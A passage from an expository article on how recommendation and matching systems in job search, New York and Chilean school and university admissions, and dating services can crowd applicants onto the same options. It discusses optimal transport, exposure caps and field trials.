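| JoLA, penalty for orphans | 0.39 | 51% | −0.95 |
| JoLA, penalties for orphans and popular jobs | 0.39 | 57% | −0.97 |
| JoLA, penalty for congestion | 0.38 | 64% | −0.98 |

ReCon and the version of JoLA with both penalties have the same congestion score, −0.97, but 49 per cent of vacancies reach eight recommendations under one and 57 per cent under the other. The congestion penalty helped orphan jobs more than the penalty designed for them, probably because taking recommendations away from popular jobs frees those recommendations for other jobs.

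### A worse match for other people's sake

In the example, Gita sees job 2, where her chance is 0.8, although she could have had 0.9 at job 1. She could reasonably object if the software told her this. Alfonso Naya and colleagues recognise that such sacrifices might be an obstacle to using transport. In their data, chances after competition were better with transport at every point they reported, from the worst-placed tenth of job seekers to the best-placed. But this compares the two distributions without tracking individuals, so anyone who was first in the queue for a popular job could still end up with a worse chance.

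Gita can also look for jobs on her own. If employers prefer applicants with higher scores, the employer at job 1 would rather have Gita than Hugo, and she would rather have that job, so the two could ignore the recommendation and match with each other. Economists call an assignment stable when no such pair exists. The stable assignment here sends Gita to job 1, Hugo to job 2 and Iris to job 3, with 1.6 expected hires instead of 2.0. People have less reason to ignore a stable assignment, but it can produce fewer hires. *Improving the Diversity and Fairness in Job Recommendations* uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm to find stable assignments and compares this method with ReCon on real application data. The Gale–Shapley method spread recommendations more evenly.

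Bied, Perennes and colleagues (2023), in *RECTO*, a French-language version of the Paris study, suggest estimating how much different people mind risk and competition, and allowing more crowding for those who mind it less.

### Column totals and capacity

ReCon gives every job the same column total, so a warehouse with 50 openings gets no more attention than a shop with one. Bied, Perennes and colleagues point out that the column totals can instead be proportional to the number of places. If job 1 in the example had two places, the best plan would send Hugo and Iris there and Gita to job 2, for 2.3 expected hires. With equal totals, the plan would still give 2.0.

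Fixed totals also force each job's column to reach its total even when nobody suits the job. This explains why random draws from the French transport plan gave the median person only a 1.1 per cent chance. An upper limit on each column, with no minimum, would avoid sending people to jobs they have no realistic chance of getting. The right limit depends on the chance of a hire and the adoption rate, as in the example of the ten job seekers. Under a fixed limit, every recommendation below it counts as equally useful, whereas La Bonne Boîte's planner gave each further application less weight.

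### What past hires cannot show

Recall measures how well a method reproduces past hires. In the Paris test, the 450 hires involved at most about 3 per cent of the 14,200 vacancies. A method that moves recommendations to the other 97 per cent has lower recall, even if people would have applied for those jobs and got them. The fall in recall from 31 to 15 per cent may therefore overstate the harm to job seekers, but past data can't show by how much.

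The same researchers also tested their method on data about 2,475 married couples. Each person has exactly one partner, so the real matches are spread evenly, as the method tries to spread its recommendations. Transport with ε = 0.1 raised the coverage of first recommendations from 49 to 73 per cent, while recall in the top 10 fell only from 27.9 to 27.0 per cent.

The choice of data can also hide the problem. The CareerBuilder samples exclude vacancies with fewer than four applications, which removes most of the real orphans. Nathan and colleagues note that the employment service's own data contain far more orphans.

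A field trial could show more than further tests of this kind. In 2021, Alfonso Naya and colleagues planned to randomise small local markets, using transport in some and separate rankings in others. The experiments of 2022 and 2023 compared separate rankings only with each other, and *RECTO* repeats the call for randomised trials. In a comparison within one town, the two kinds of list would interfere with each other, making transport look less useful than it is. Randomising whole markets would avoid this.

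## New York high schools: recommendations that keep the promised chances

The French researchers had to assume how many applications an employer would consider. School admissions in New York are easier to predict, because a computer assigns the places by fixed rules and the school authority keeps every student's application. Researchers can change some of the applications, rerun the process and see who would get in. Chiang and colleagues used such simulations to decide how many students they could safely recommend each programme to, and then tested the recommendations on real applicants in the autumn of 2025.

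### Ranked lists and published chances

New York has about 400 high schools, which offer about 900 programmes between them. In the autumn of eighth grade, when most are about 13, students list the programmes they want in order of preference. Each programme sorts its applicants into priority groups, for example by borough or grades, and a random lottery number decides between students in the same group. The city then runs deferred acceptance, the algorithm of Gale and Shapley:

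1. Each student applies to the first programme on their list.
2. Each programme provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to the next programme on their list. Programmes compare the new applicants with the ones they have kept, and again keep the highest-ranked.
4. The process stops when no rejected student has a programme left to try, and the provisional places become offers.

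Suppose Jonas lists programme A and then B, while Kim lists B first. If A rejects Jonas and B ranks him above Kim, he can still take B's last seat from her. Listing A first does not lower his chance of getting into B, so students do best to list programmes in their true order of preference.

Since the 2024–25 admissions year, the application site has shown students their chance of an offer from most programmes. According to *Chances of an Offer*, a guide for families from NYC Public Schools, "high" means an expected chance of 99 per cent, "medium" means that about half of students can expect an offer, and "low" means a chance of 1 per cent. To calculate these, economists affiliated with MIT's Blueprint Labs re-ran the previous year's match 1,000 times with small changes to the applications. They counted how often a student with given characteristics, including the lottery number, got an offer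 from each programme. NYC Public Schools tells families that a high chance doesn't guarantee an offer, and that it doesn't know how seeing the chances will affect where people apply.

### One list for a whole school

Before the city published these chances, researchers had tried to help students by giving them lists of good schools nearby. *When Do Informational Interventions Work?* (Cohodes, Corcoran and colleagues, 2022) reports the larger of two trials. The researchers randomly assigned 473 middle schools to a control group or to one of three kinds of help. One was a sheet, the same for every student at a middle school, listing 26 nearby high schools with graduation rates above 75 per cent. Most of the listed schools had taken at least one student from that middle school in the previous six years.

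In the control group, 39 per cent of students enrolled at a high school with a graduation rate below 75 per cent. The printed sheet lowered this share by 6.1 percentage points. An app that recommended schools based on students' interests and travel time had about the same effect, and a search tool lowered the share by 5.1 points. The same sheet on a website had no clear effect, probably because few students opened it. Fewer than half of the middle schools that received only the web version recorded five or more visits.

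Students who got help were slightly more likely to get their first choice, which Cohodes and colleagues took as a sign that the better schools had spare room. However, students at treated and control schools were competing for the same seats, so the measured gains may be inflated by helped students taking seats from control students, as in an ordinary trial of job advice. Students who got help were also about half a percentage point less likely to get any offer in the first round.

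A uniform list must either be limited to programmes that nearly everyone can get into or send many students to competitive programmes that will reject them. Chiang and colleagues wanted to recommend competitive programmes. They defined a high-performing school as one with a graduation rate of at least 95 per cent and good scores for college readiness and safety, which about 16 per cent of the city's schools met. Of the 56 programmes at these schools with published chances, only four offered a high chance of admission to at least half of the students the researchers wanted to reach.

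They simulated what would happen if all these students got a list of every high-performing programme within 45 minutes of their middle school, and one in five followed it. In the simulation, 41 of the 56 programmes rejected more than half of the recommended applicants. The earlier lists were probably less harmful, because they included less selective schools and left out most schools that had never taken anyone from the student's middle school.

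### Recommending only where the chance is high

The published chances allowed Chiang and colleagues to give each student a different list. They focused on 240 middle schools that sent less than 15 per cent of their students to high-performing high schools. These middle schools supplied about a third of the city's new high school students but only 11.5 per cent of those at high-performing schools. A student at one of them was eligible for a recommendation if the programme met three conditions:

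- the student had a high chance of an offer;
- the journey from home took no more than 45 minutes;
- the student's middle school had sent less than 2 per cent of its students there the year before.

About 11,500 students in the 2024–25 data were eligible for at least one programme. The city has told them that they are almost certain to get into these programmes, but it calculated those chances from the previous year's applications. Recommending every eligible programme to each student would change the applications, which could make the promised chances inaccurate.

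Suppose a programme has 100 seats and admits the applicants with the lowest lottery numbers. Last year it had 150 applicants, with numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it admitted everyone below about 0.67. The city allows some margin and rates the chances of students with numbers below 0.6 as high. Without recommendations, the same 150 people would apply this year, and 90 of them would have a high chance. The school authority now recommends the programme to 300 other students, with numbers spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, and one in five adds it to the top of their list.

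The programme now has 150 applicants with a high chance but only 100 seats. It admits students with numbers below 0.4, so the promised 99 per cent chance has fallen to 67 per cent. It rejects 20 of the 60 students who followed the recommendation, and 30 students who had a high chance and would have applied anyway.

Chiang and colleagues simulated the same rule, which they call the naive approach, on real applications from 2024–25. They assumed that a fixed share of the students with recommendations would each add one recommended programme, picked at random, to the top of their list. The acceptance rate of high-chance applicants fell below 80 per cent at 7 of the 56 programmes when 20 per cent of these students did so, and at 15 when 50 per cent did.

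Students with the fewest options were the least likely to get in. At 20 per cent adoption, students who followed a recommendation got in 91.3 per cent of the time if they were eligible for five or more programmes, but only 51.6 per cent if they were eligible for one. Everyone in the simulation adopted at most one recommendation, so the difference came from where the students lived. In areas with few good programmes, the recommender sends most eligible students to the same one. Bronx Latin was the only school in the Bronx with an eligible programme, and 1,304 students had no other eligible programme.

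### Finding the caps by re-running the match

The method of Chiang and colleagues starts from a constraint on every programme:

high-chance students admitted / high-chance students who effectively apply ≥ L

A student effectively applies to a programme only if every programme higher on their list rejects them. L, the lowest acceptable rate, was 80 per cent in the simulations and 95 per cent in the real trial. The full definition sets the same minimum for the students who received the recommendation, but the researchers left this out when calculating the caps because the groups at some programmes were too small to give reliable rates.

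To meet the constraint, they put an exposure cap on each programme. In the example with 100 seats, 90 high-chance students apply anyway, so the largest safe cap depends on the target and on how many people follow the advice:

| Lowest acceptable rate | Cap if 20% follow | Cap if 40% follow |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 175 | 87 |
| 95% | 76 | 38 |

A real programme needs a simulation instead of this arithmetic, because its applicants also apply elsewhere and it may have several priority groups. The software finds the caps from the previous year's applications:

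1. It sets each programme's cap to the number of eligible students, so that the caps have no effect.
2. It shares out recommendations within the caps, simulates which students follow them, and runs deferred acceptance.
3. It takes each programme in turn and lowers its cap to the highest value that meets the constraint.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no cap changes.

The method has to repeat its steps because a change at one programme affects how many students apply to the others. Since the simulation randomly picks which students follow the advice, the software actually used also raises a cap again if the acceptance rate is comfortably above the target. Calculating caps for all 56 programmes took about 24 hours.

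### Spreading the recommendations

When the new applicants arrive, the software no longer needs to simulate anything. It only has to decide which students get the limited number of recommendations. It does this with an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which the answers must be whole numbers. If k(i) is the number of recommendations that student *i* gets, the software maximises

sum of √k(i) over all students

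while keeping each programme within its cap and recommending it only to eligible students.

The square root grows more slowly as k rises, so a student's first recommendation adds more to the sum than the second. Suppose programmes P, Q and R each have a cap of one. Jonas has recommendations for Q and R. Kim has one for P but is also eligible for Q. Lea, who is eligible only for P, has none. If the software moves Q from Jonas to Kim and P from Kim to Lea, each student has one recommendation. The total is still three, but the sum of square roots rises from 2.41 to 3.

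Chiang and colleagues prove that if each extra recommendation to a student adds less value than the one before, the same allocations are best whatever the exact values. These allocations give at least one recommendation to as many students as possible, then a second to as many as possible, and so on. The proof shows that the possible allocations form a matroid, a mathematical structure in which always taking the most valuable step available leads to the best overall result. This works because chains of swaps, like the one from Jonas to Kim to Lea, let a recommendation reach a student who is not eligible for any programme with room left under its cap.

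### What the main theorem guarantees

A set of caps is safe if the resulting recommendations satisfy the constraint at every programme. By the main theorem, the method produces, on average, at least L times as many matches to recommended programmes as any allocation could under any safe set of caps. With L = 0.95, this is at least 95 per cent of the best possible number.

The theorem relies on two assumptions. The first is that a student with k recommendations follows one of them with probability q(k) and ranks that programme first. Each extra recommendation raises this probability by less than the one before, and students never apply to an eligible programme that wasn't recommended to them. The second is that every programme meets the constraint before any recommendations go out, and that raising one programme's cap can make that programme more crowded but never makes another one more crowded.

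The proof first shows that the software finds the highest safe caps, meaning that every programme's cap is at least as high as in any other safe set. The software starts with caps at least as high as those in any given safe set. When it considers a programme, the caps at all the other programmes are still at least as high as in the safe set, and by assumption this can't make the programme more crowded than it would be under the safe set. The programme's cap in the safe set would therefore still meet the constraint, so the software never has to go below it.

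The rest of the proof compares the number of matches with the number of students who follow a recommendation. The allocation that maximises the sum of square roots also maximises the expected number of followers, the sum of q(k(i)), because q has shrinking increments too. Under any allocation, there can be no more matches than followers. Under a safe one, at least a share L of the followers get in. Therefore:

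matches under the method ≥ L × followers under the method ≥ L × followers under any other allocation ≥ L × matches under that allocation

The assumption about crowding may not always hold. When a recommended student takes the last seat at one programme, the student who loses it applies to the next programme on their list, which can then become more crowded. Students also apply to some of these programmes without a recommendation. Chiang and colleagues point out that their guarantee for the caps does not apply directly to the software they used, which checks each constraint with a single random simulation. The evidence that the method works comes from the simulations, though the theorem helps explain why it should.

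### Three policies in the simulation

Chiang and colleagues compared the naive approach with two versions that used caps. One only maximised the total number of recommendations, and the other also spread them with the square root. The table gives the results for the applicants of 2024–25:

| | Recommendations | Students reached | Followers admitted | Matches to recommended programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
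| **20% follow** | | | | |
| Naive | 26,325 | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Caps | 16,175 | 7,838 | 98% | 1,520 |
| Caps and spreading | 16,175 | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |
| **50% follow** | | | | |
| Naive | 26,325 | 11,417 | 45% | 2,589 |
| Caps | 7,022 | 4,608 | 92% | 2,130 |
| Caps and spreading | 7,021 | 6,227 | 80% | 2,515 |

Caps alone reduce the number of matches because they cut off almost a third of students at 20 per cent adoption and well over half at 50 per cent. Spreading the same number of recommendations brings many of them back. At 20 per cent adoption, the full method produces 147 more matches than the naive approach with about 10,000 fewer recommendations.

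At 50 per cent adoption, the naive approach gets 74 more matches, but about 3,100 of the students who follow it are rejected, compared with about 600 under the full method. If the city cared only about the number of matches, it would have little reason to use caps here, since a rejected student moves on to the next programme. The argument for caps depends on the value of reliable forecasts. Families use high-chance programmes to make sure they get at least one offer, and if many of those chances are wrong at once, some students may get no offer at all. Earlier simulations by several of the same researchers found that many students went unmatched when everyone switched at once to the applications that would have been best for each student alone.

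The full method also helped students with few options. Among those eligible for only one programme, 76.2 per cent got in, up from 51.6 per cent under the naive approach, while the rate for students eligible for five or more rose from 91.3 to 95.8 per cent. In the postal areas where Bronx Latin was the only school any student was eligible for, adding spreading to caps raised the number of matches there from 9 to 25. But 630 students in those areas had no other eligible programme, so sharing out recommendations more fairly did little to solve the shortage of good schools nearby.

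These simulations are a favourable test because the researchers calculated and judged the caps using the same year's applications. The results also depend on correctly guessing what share of students will follow the advice. If more do than expected, the acceptance rate falls below the target, and if fewer do, the caps keep recommendations from students who could have used them.

### The trial of 2025

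For the real trial, Chiang and colleagues worked with the school authority to choose cautious settings. They required an acceptance rate of 95 per cent and assumed that as many as 40 per cent of students would follow the advice. They used only 15 programmes, none in the Bronx or Staten Island, and aimed to give recommendations to about 500 students.

They first randomised whole middle schools to have none, half or all of their eligible students treated, then randomly chose which students to treat in the half-treated schools. The French and Danish job trials used similar two-stage designs. Only students who had opened an application but not yet submitted it could take part, because the city gives out lottery numbers when students open their applications. The treatment group had 444 students and the control group had 822.

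Parents of treated students got emails listing nearby high-performing programmes where their child had a high chance of admission. Families could already find this information elsewhere, so the trial tests the effect of pointing it out to them.

To make the groups comparable, the researchers also had to work out which programmes they would have recommended to the control students. Because recommendations were capped, each student's recommendations depended on who else was competing for them, so the researchers couldn't add control students to the treatment group one at a time. They reran the allocation as if the two groups had swapped places, and scaled the caps to the size of the control group.

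| | Treatment | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked a recommended programme | 16.4% | 10.5% | 0.011 |
| Matched to a recommended programme | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.071 |

For the control group, "recommended" programmes are those the students would have been recommended. The emails clearly changed where students applied. The evidence that they changed where students got in is weaker, and the p-value rises to 0.104 without adjusting for borough and school size. The percentages correspond to 25 matches in the treatment group and 27 in the control group, which was almost twice as large.

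None of the recommended programmes rejected a treated student, but only 25 students effectively applied to one. The other 48 who listed a recommended programme got a place they had ranked higher. If the true rejection rate were 11 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no rejections among 25 applicants, so the result is consistent with the target of 95 per cent but can't confirm it.

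The trial provides even less evidence on whether the caps prevented crowding. Treated students were eligible for 1.65 programmes on average and got recommendations for 1.60 of them, so the caps removed only about 3 per cent of the recommendations the naive approach would have sent. The emails led to perhaps a dozen extra matches across 15 programmes, so the naive approach would probably have caused no visible crowding either.

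The caps allowed for 40 per cent of students following the advice, but far fewer did. The simulations assumed that everyone who follows a recommendation ranks it first, but only 3.8 per cent of treated students ranked a recommended programme first, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. This difference could be due to chance.

Some of the advice may also have spread to students who got no email. At half-treated middle schools, these students ranked recommended programmes more often than students at schools where nobody got an email, by about 8 percentage points (p = 0.044). If they heard about the programmes from classmates, the main comparison understates the effect of the emails. Chiang and colleagues caution that the estimate comes from few students and may reflect other differences between the schools.

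### Caps from last year's applications

The software calculates caps before this year's students have applied. To see how much this matters, Chiang and colleagues recalculated the caps for the 15 programmes using applications from 2025–26. The caps from the two years were strongly correlated (0.945), but individual caps differed by 48 on average, compared with an average cap of 144.

Four programmes accounted for nearly all of the overall fall in caps. Their caps dropped to zero because so many more students had applied that the admission rate for high-chance applicants had fallen below 95 per cent even without further recommendations. Using the previous year's caps would have added still more applicants to programmes whose published chances were already too high. The other 11 caps rose or fell with little overall change.

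Part of the difference comes from the data. The researchers had the published chances only for students in the two batches of the trial, perhaps half of all eligible students, which held down the new caps at five programmes. The rules and seats also changed. The researchers' copy of the matching process reproduced 98.2 per cent of the results for 2024–25, but only 88.6 per cent for the following year.

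A larger roll-out would therefore need a wide margin for error, which would reduce the number of students it could help. The published chances add to the uncertainty, since seeing "high" next to a programme may lead students to apply whether or not they receive an email. Nobody has yet measured how much this alone shifts applications.

### Who gives up a seat

The constraint protects high-chance students, so the losses fall on applicants just below them. In the example with 100 seats, ten applicants with lottery numbers between 0.6 and 0.67 would have got in last year. Once ten high-chance students follow the recommendation, all ten of these applicants lose their places, while every high-chance applicant still gets in.

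Chiang and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated the full method at 20 per cent adoption. The average acceptance rate fell from 63.8 to 49.0 per cent for medium-chance applicants and from 8.4 to 5.6 per cent for low-chance applicants. At two programmes, fewer than 1 per cent of medium-chance applicants got in. The city's "medium" label was still accurate for most of these applicants, because it covers every chance between 1 and 99 per cent, but their chances were clearly worse.

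About 76 per cent of the students who lost seats qualified for free or cheaper school lunches, compared with 86 per cent of those who gained a seat and 73 per cent of all students. Only 13 per cent of those who lost seats came from the middle schools that the project was trying to help. The method therefore moved seats towards the students it was meant for, but mostly from other students of modest means. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the city values sending more students from these middle schools to its best programmes.

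Only 28 of the 56 programmes had empty seats in 2025, so many of the gains had to mean losses for other students. Besbes and colleagues showed that when every seat will be filled anyway, advice raises average welfare only by matching people to places that suit them better. The trial's recommendations took account of each student's travel time and chance of getting in, but not their interests. In a survey after the trial, the most common reason families gave for not listing a recommended programme was that its subject didn't match their child's interests.

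Matching to a recommended programme therefore doesn't prove that a student is better off. Treated students did not attend high schools with clearly higher graduation rates than control students did, and the difference in college readiness was inconclusive. Some students may have followed the advice without knowing much about the programme. Chiang and colleagues also note that their measures of school quality don't distinguish schools that improve students' results from schools that admit students who would have done well anywhere.

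Finally, they estimated how many students could get places through this kind of advice if every student followed it. Under caps that kept the acceptance rate of high-chance applicants at 95 per cent, the 15 programmes could have admitted 873 of the 4,982 eligible students in 2024–25. Only 42 of those students went to one of the programmes that year, so the advice could reach many more students than it did in the trial. But more than four in five would still have to go elsewhere, and admitting more of them would mean adding seats or taking seats from other high-chance students.

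## Chile's school admissions: advice to a whole country

New York's trial reached only a few hundred families. In Chile, the education ministry has let researchers test admission advice on hundreds of thousands of applicants at a time, enough that crowding should be easy to see. The results vary with both the kind of advice and the number of people who received it.

### A national platform that warns families

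Chile started assigning school places through a single online system, the Sistema de Admisión Escolar, in 2016, and extended it to the whole country by 2020. It covers almost all public and subsidised private schools, from pre-kindergarten to the last year of secondary school. As in New York, families rank schools and a computer runs deferred acceptance. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority*, a 2026 analysis of the system, explains that children who already attend a school keep their place there if they don't get one they prefer.

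Families can list many schools, but more than 60 per cent list three or fewer. Neilson (2025), in *A Decade of Centralized School Choice in Chile*, attributes this to families overestimating their chances at popular schools and knowing little about the others. Many recognised the names of fewer than half of the schools near their home. Neilson, an economist at Yale, is an author of all the trials in Chile described below and runs ConsiliumBots, a company with ministry contracts related to school assignment.

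Under deferred acceptance, listing more schools doesn't hurt a family's chances at the ones they prefer. But finding another school takes time, and *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* (Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues, 2021) argues that families stop looking when they wrongly think they are sure of a place. The platform therefore estimates each family's risk of getting no place while they fill in the form. It shows an orange warning if the risk is raised, and a red one with suggested alternatives if it is high.

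Neilson reports that the warnings raised the share of families who added at least one school by about 20 percentage points and lowered the predicted risk of getting no place by about 3 points. In a 2026 lecture, *AI Supported Digital School Choice*, Neilson said the risk fell by 58 per cent among families who responded to the warning. These figures cover only the families who saw a warning and don't measure the effect on families competing with them.

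### Advice for university applicants

In *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) also looked for effects on competitors. They worked with Chile's separate national system for university places, in which students ranked up to ten programmes and each programme admitted applicants by score. A programme's cut-off is the score of the last student it admitted.

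In the 2022 admissions round, students had five days to apply. The researchers built a personal website for each student who applied in the first two days, and the ministry emailed the links on the third day, while students could still change their lists. About 29 per cent of the 107,663 early applicants who stayed in the process opened their site.

All the websites gave general information about the programmes on the student's list. One randomly chosen group also saw recent cut-offs, and another saw the cut-offs and warnings based on their estimated chances:

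- if the chance at a programme was below 1 per cent, a red alert encouraged the student to add others;
- if the chance of getting any place was below 99 per cent, the site recommended adding safer programmes;
- if the chance at the first choice was above 99 per cent, it suggested considering more ambitious ones.

Two other groups, which saw neither cut-offs nor warnings, served as the control. The table compares them with the group that got both.

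| | Control group | Effect of cut-offs and warnings, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their list | 13.5% | +1.4 |
| Got a place, if their first list would have won none | 2.8% | +1.2 |
| Got a place they preferred, if their first list would have won one | 3.3% | +0.6 |
| Gained in either way and were still in the programme two years later | 2.1% | +0.7 |

The rise in the second row is 44 per cent, from a low base. After a correction for testing several outcomes at once, the p-values are about 0.1 for the second and third rows and 0.01 for the fourth. Students who saw only the cut-offs changed their lists about as often, but their admission results did not clearly improve.

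To look for displacement, Larroucau and colleagues re-ran the assignment as if students in the two groups with cut-offs had kept their first lists. They found that changes to these lists had caused 206 late applicants to lose a place or be assigned to a programme they liked less. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of the control group were harmed in this way. The students who gained got into 910 different programmes, so at least 910 students gained.

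Most of the gains didn't displace other applicants. Twenty per cent of the system's 147,056 places stayed empty that year, and 55 per cent of programmes had vacancies. The advice also sent students to different programmes. The typical programme that admitted any of these students admitted only one.

Larroucau and colleagues then simulated giving the full advice to all early applicants. The share who got a place when their first list would have left them without one rose by 0.54 percentage points, and the share who improved their place rose by 0.36 points. These gains are roughly half the size of those in the experiment, a difference the researchers attribute to congestion. The simulation may overstate congestion because it drew repeatedly from a limited set of student lists, which made applicants more alike than they really are.

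### The national version for universities

The ministry offered the websites to all early applicants in 2023. A new scoring scale had made the old cut-offs useless, so the websites showed provisional ones based on the applications received so far. They also let students search every programme in the system.

Because there was no untreated group, the researchers sent some randomly chosen students a WhatsApp message reminding them to open the site. Among students whose first list would have won them no place, opening the site because of the message raised the chance of getting one by 3.5 percentage points. About 6 per cent of students in this group who got no message won a place. Among students whose first list would have won them a place, opening it because of the message raised the chance of a better one by 3.6 points, from about 6.8 per cent.

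The effects were larger than in the experiment, although everyone in the target group could now use the site. But students with and without the message competed for the same places, as in an ordinary trial of job advice, so this comparison can't show how many gains were other students' losses. The evidence on displacement still comes from the 2022 assignments and the simulation.

### Advice to entire neighbourhoods

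*Spillover and Congestion Effects of Large-Scale Information Interventions* (Allende, Neilson and Ochoa, 2025) reports on a trial in Chile's school system that compared whole areas and covered 379,460 applicants. The researchers grouped families into local markets by where they lived and which schools were nearby, then randomly chose the markets in which families would get personal advice.

All families received a general report. Families in the treated markets also received an email and a WhatsApp message listing schools within two kilometres and the estimated chance of admission to each. In the trial's registration, *Identifying The Spillover and Congestion Effects of Large Scale Information Interventions*, Allende, Gallego and Neilson (2020) planned 212 markets, half of them treated. Each had a buffer zone to keep it separate from its neighbours.

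The researchers also ran a small trial inside the control markets. They gave the advice to individual families who lived at least half a kilometre apart, so that hardly any of their neighbours would have it. Comparing the two trials shows how much the effect of advice changes when everyone nearby gets it too.

Families who received advice added schools and reordered their lists, especially those who had been at high risk of getting no place. Fewer children went without a place in the treated markets than in the control markets, and Allende and colleagues found no harmful congestion and no losses among untreated neighbours. The fall in risk was somewhat larger in the small trial than in the market-wide one. Mild congestion would produce this difference, since advice would still help a family, but slightly less when its neighbours had it too.

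The published summary of the trial gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how large the gain was or how much congestion the researchers could have detected. It also leaves out some of the outcomes listed in the trial's registration, including the test scores of the schools that children went on to attend and the number of applications to the best third of schools in each market. Those would show whether the advice made the top schools more crowded.

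### When everyone learns which schools are best

Advice about school quality can lead families to choose the same schools. Allende, Gallego and Neilson studied this in *Approximating the Equilibrium Effects of Informed School Choice* (2019), using an experiment from 2010, before the national platform existed. The figures here come from the paper's March 2026 version.

Researchers visited parents' meetings at 133 preschools for low-income families. At some preschools, chosen at random, parents watched a video about why the choice of school matters and got a report card with the test scores, fees and locations of nearby primary schools. The report card led parents who had not yet enrolled their child to choose schools with about 0.1 standard deviations more value added, a measure of how much a school improves its pupils' results. Their children later scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher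 in fourth grade.

The experiment included only 1,832 families, too few to fill up the good schools. To predict what would happen if many more families had report cards, the researchers built a model of 53 urban school markets and set its parameters so that families in the model responded as families had in the experiment. The table shows the predicted rise, in standard deviations, in the average quality of the schools that children attend.

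| | Low-income families | All families |
|---|---|---|
| Every school can take everyone who wants to come | 0.186 | 0.122 |
| Schools have limited places | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| Limited places, and private schools improve in response | 0.229 | 0.166 |
| The same, if improving costs schools 10 per cent more | 0.147 | 0.057 |

"All families" includes those with the most educated parents, who get no report cards in the model. In the second row, some of these families lose places at better schools to families who got report cards.

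Limited places reduce the gain by about 40 per cent for low-income families and by half overall. Some gain remains because schools in the model fill, on average, only 73 per cent of their places. Without spare places, as in the model by Besbes and colleagues, there could have been no average gain.

### How schools might respond

The third row depends on how much families' choices reward schools for improving. In the model, a private school that can still grow provides

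quality = quality under perfect competition − 1 / responsiveness

where responsiveness is the proportional rise in enrolment for a small improvement in quality. Report cards make families pay more attention to quality, which raises the median responsiveness from 1.55 to 2.37. The amount subtracted falls from 0.65 to 0.42, so a typical school improves by roughly 0.23 standard deviations in the first round, before it reacts to its competitors' improvements.

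Full schools cannot enroll more pupils, but they can attract more low-income children, who bring a larger government subsidy and have priority in admission. Public schools do not change in these calculations.

Allende and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from the small experiment would understate the benefit of informing everyone. This holds in the third row, where low-income families gain more than the 0.186 in the first row. But if improving costs schools 10 per cent more, low-income families gain less than 0.186, and the average gain for all families is slightly smaller than if schools had not responded at all. Costs could plausibly rise by this much if many schools tried to hire better teachers at once.

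How schools would respond is also a prediction, since no government has yet carried out this policy nationwide. Even if the prediction is right, schools would take time to improve, so children who apply in the first years would face the crowding before schools get better.

### Why researchers both found and did not find congestion

Chiang and colleagues, who designed New York's caps, say that Neilson's review of the Chilean system documents congestion caused by information and recommendation tools. The neighbourhood trial, which Neilson also worked on, found no harmful congestion. These findings describe different outcomes, so they don't necessarily conflict.

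In a summary of the review, Neilson writes that congestion appears "when many families target the same desirable schools". The main result of the neighbourhood trial was the share of children left without any place, which can fall even as the most popular schools reject more applicants.

Suppose 100 families live near two schools. Alerce has 40 places and Boldo has 80, but Alerce has better results. Sixty families list only Alerce and 40 list only Boldo, and a lottery decides who gets in when a school has too many applicants. Twenty of the families who listed Alerce get no place, while 40 places at Boldo stay empty.

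One kind of advice is for families to add the other school below their first choice. Another is information on which school has better results, and it leads 20 of Boldo's families to rank Alerce first and Boldo second.

| | First-choice applicants to Alerce | Chance of a place there | Families rejected by Alerce | Families with no place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60 | 67% | 20 | 20 |
| Advice to add a school | 60 | 67% | 20 | 0 |
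| Advice about results | 80 | 50% | 40 | 30 |
| Both | 80 | 50% | 40 | 0 |

When families are advised to add a school, Alerce still rejects 20 of them, but those 20 now get empty places at Boldo. Advice about results only changes who gets into Alerce, which has 40 places either way. On average, ten of the 20 newcomers get in and the other ten return to Boldo. The ten who get in displace ten families who listed no other school, so the number of families with no place rises from 20 to 30.

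When families get both kinds of advice, far fewer children are left without a place, but rejections at Alerce double, so a researcher's conclusion depends on which outcome they count. The advice in the neighbourhood trial probably had some of each effect, because a list of nearby schools with admission chances can show families both an overlooked school with room and a better one that is already full.

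Widening the search helps only if there are spare places. If Boldo had only 40 places, 20 of the 100 families would go without one whatever schools they listed, and longer lists would only change which families missed out. A school also has to be close enough to be worth adding. Similar warnings in the Ecuadorian city of Manta had little or no effect, which Neilson attributes partly to there being fewer schools nearby and partly to weaker follow-up by WhatsApp.

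Advice about quality need not cause crowding if it points to good schools with room. Allende, Neilson and Ochoa (2025), in *Digital School Profiles, Demand, and Equity in Centralized School Choice*, report that many high-performing schools in Chile have empty places and that families underestimate how many such schools are near them. They gave about 600 randomly chosen schools an online profile with photos, text and videos. Applications to these schools rose by 20 to 25 per cent, and each enrolled about three more pupils. Some of those pupils would presumably have gone to another school, so part of this gain is a loss for neighbouring schools. The children gain if the new school suits them better, and no other child loses a place if theirs would otherwise have stayed empty.

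## Dating services: when the scarce thing is another person's attention

Unlike a school, a popular person on a dating service has no fixed number of places, but her attention is limited. She can match with thirty people in a day and will probably write to only a few of them, so each extra match makes the others less likely to hear from her. A recommender can use up her attention by sending her more admirers than she can answer.

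A dating service also differs from a film service because the recommended "item" has to agree. Researchers call a system that suggests people to people a reciprocal recommender. On most services, two users can exchange messages only if each has liked the other. Tomita (2026) writes in *MODE* that many services rank profiles by a single score that combines the two people's predicted interest in each other, for example by multiplying them. This takes account of both people's wishes, but it doesn't prevent many users from being sent to the same people.

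### Ten men and ten women

Suppose ten men and ten women use a dating service, and each man sees one woman's profile a day. The men like Rin most, but she likes few of them back. Mio likes back more than half of the men who like her.

| | Chance that a man likes her | Chance that she likes him back | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rin | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mio | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Each of the other eight | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

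A service that ranks women by how likely a man is to like them shows Rin to all ten men. If it multiplies that chance by the chance that the woman will like him back, it shows them all Mio instead. Suppose also that a woman with several matches gets to know only one of the men.

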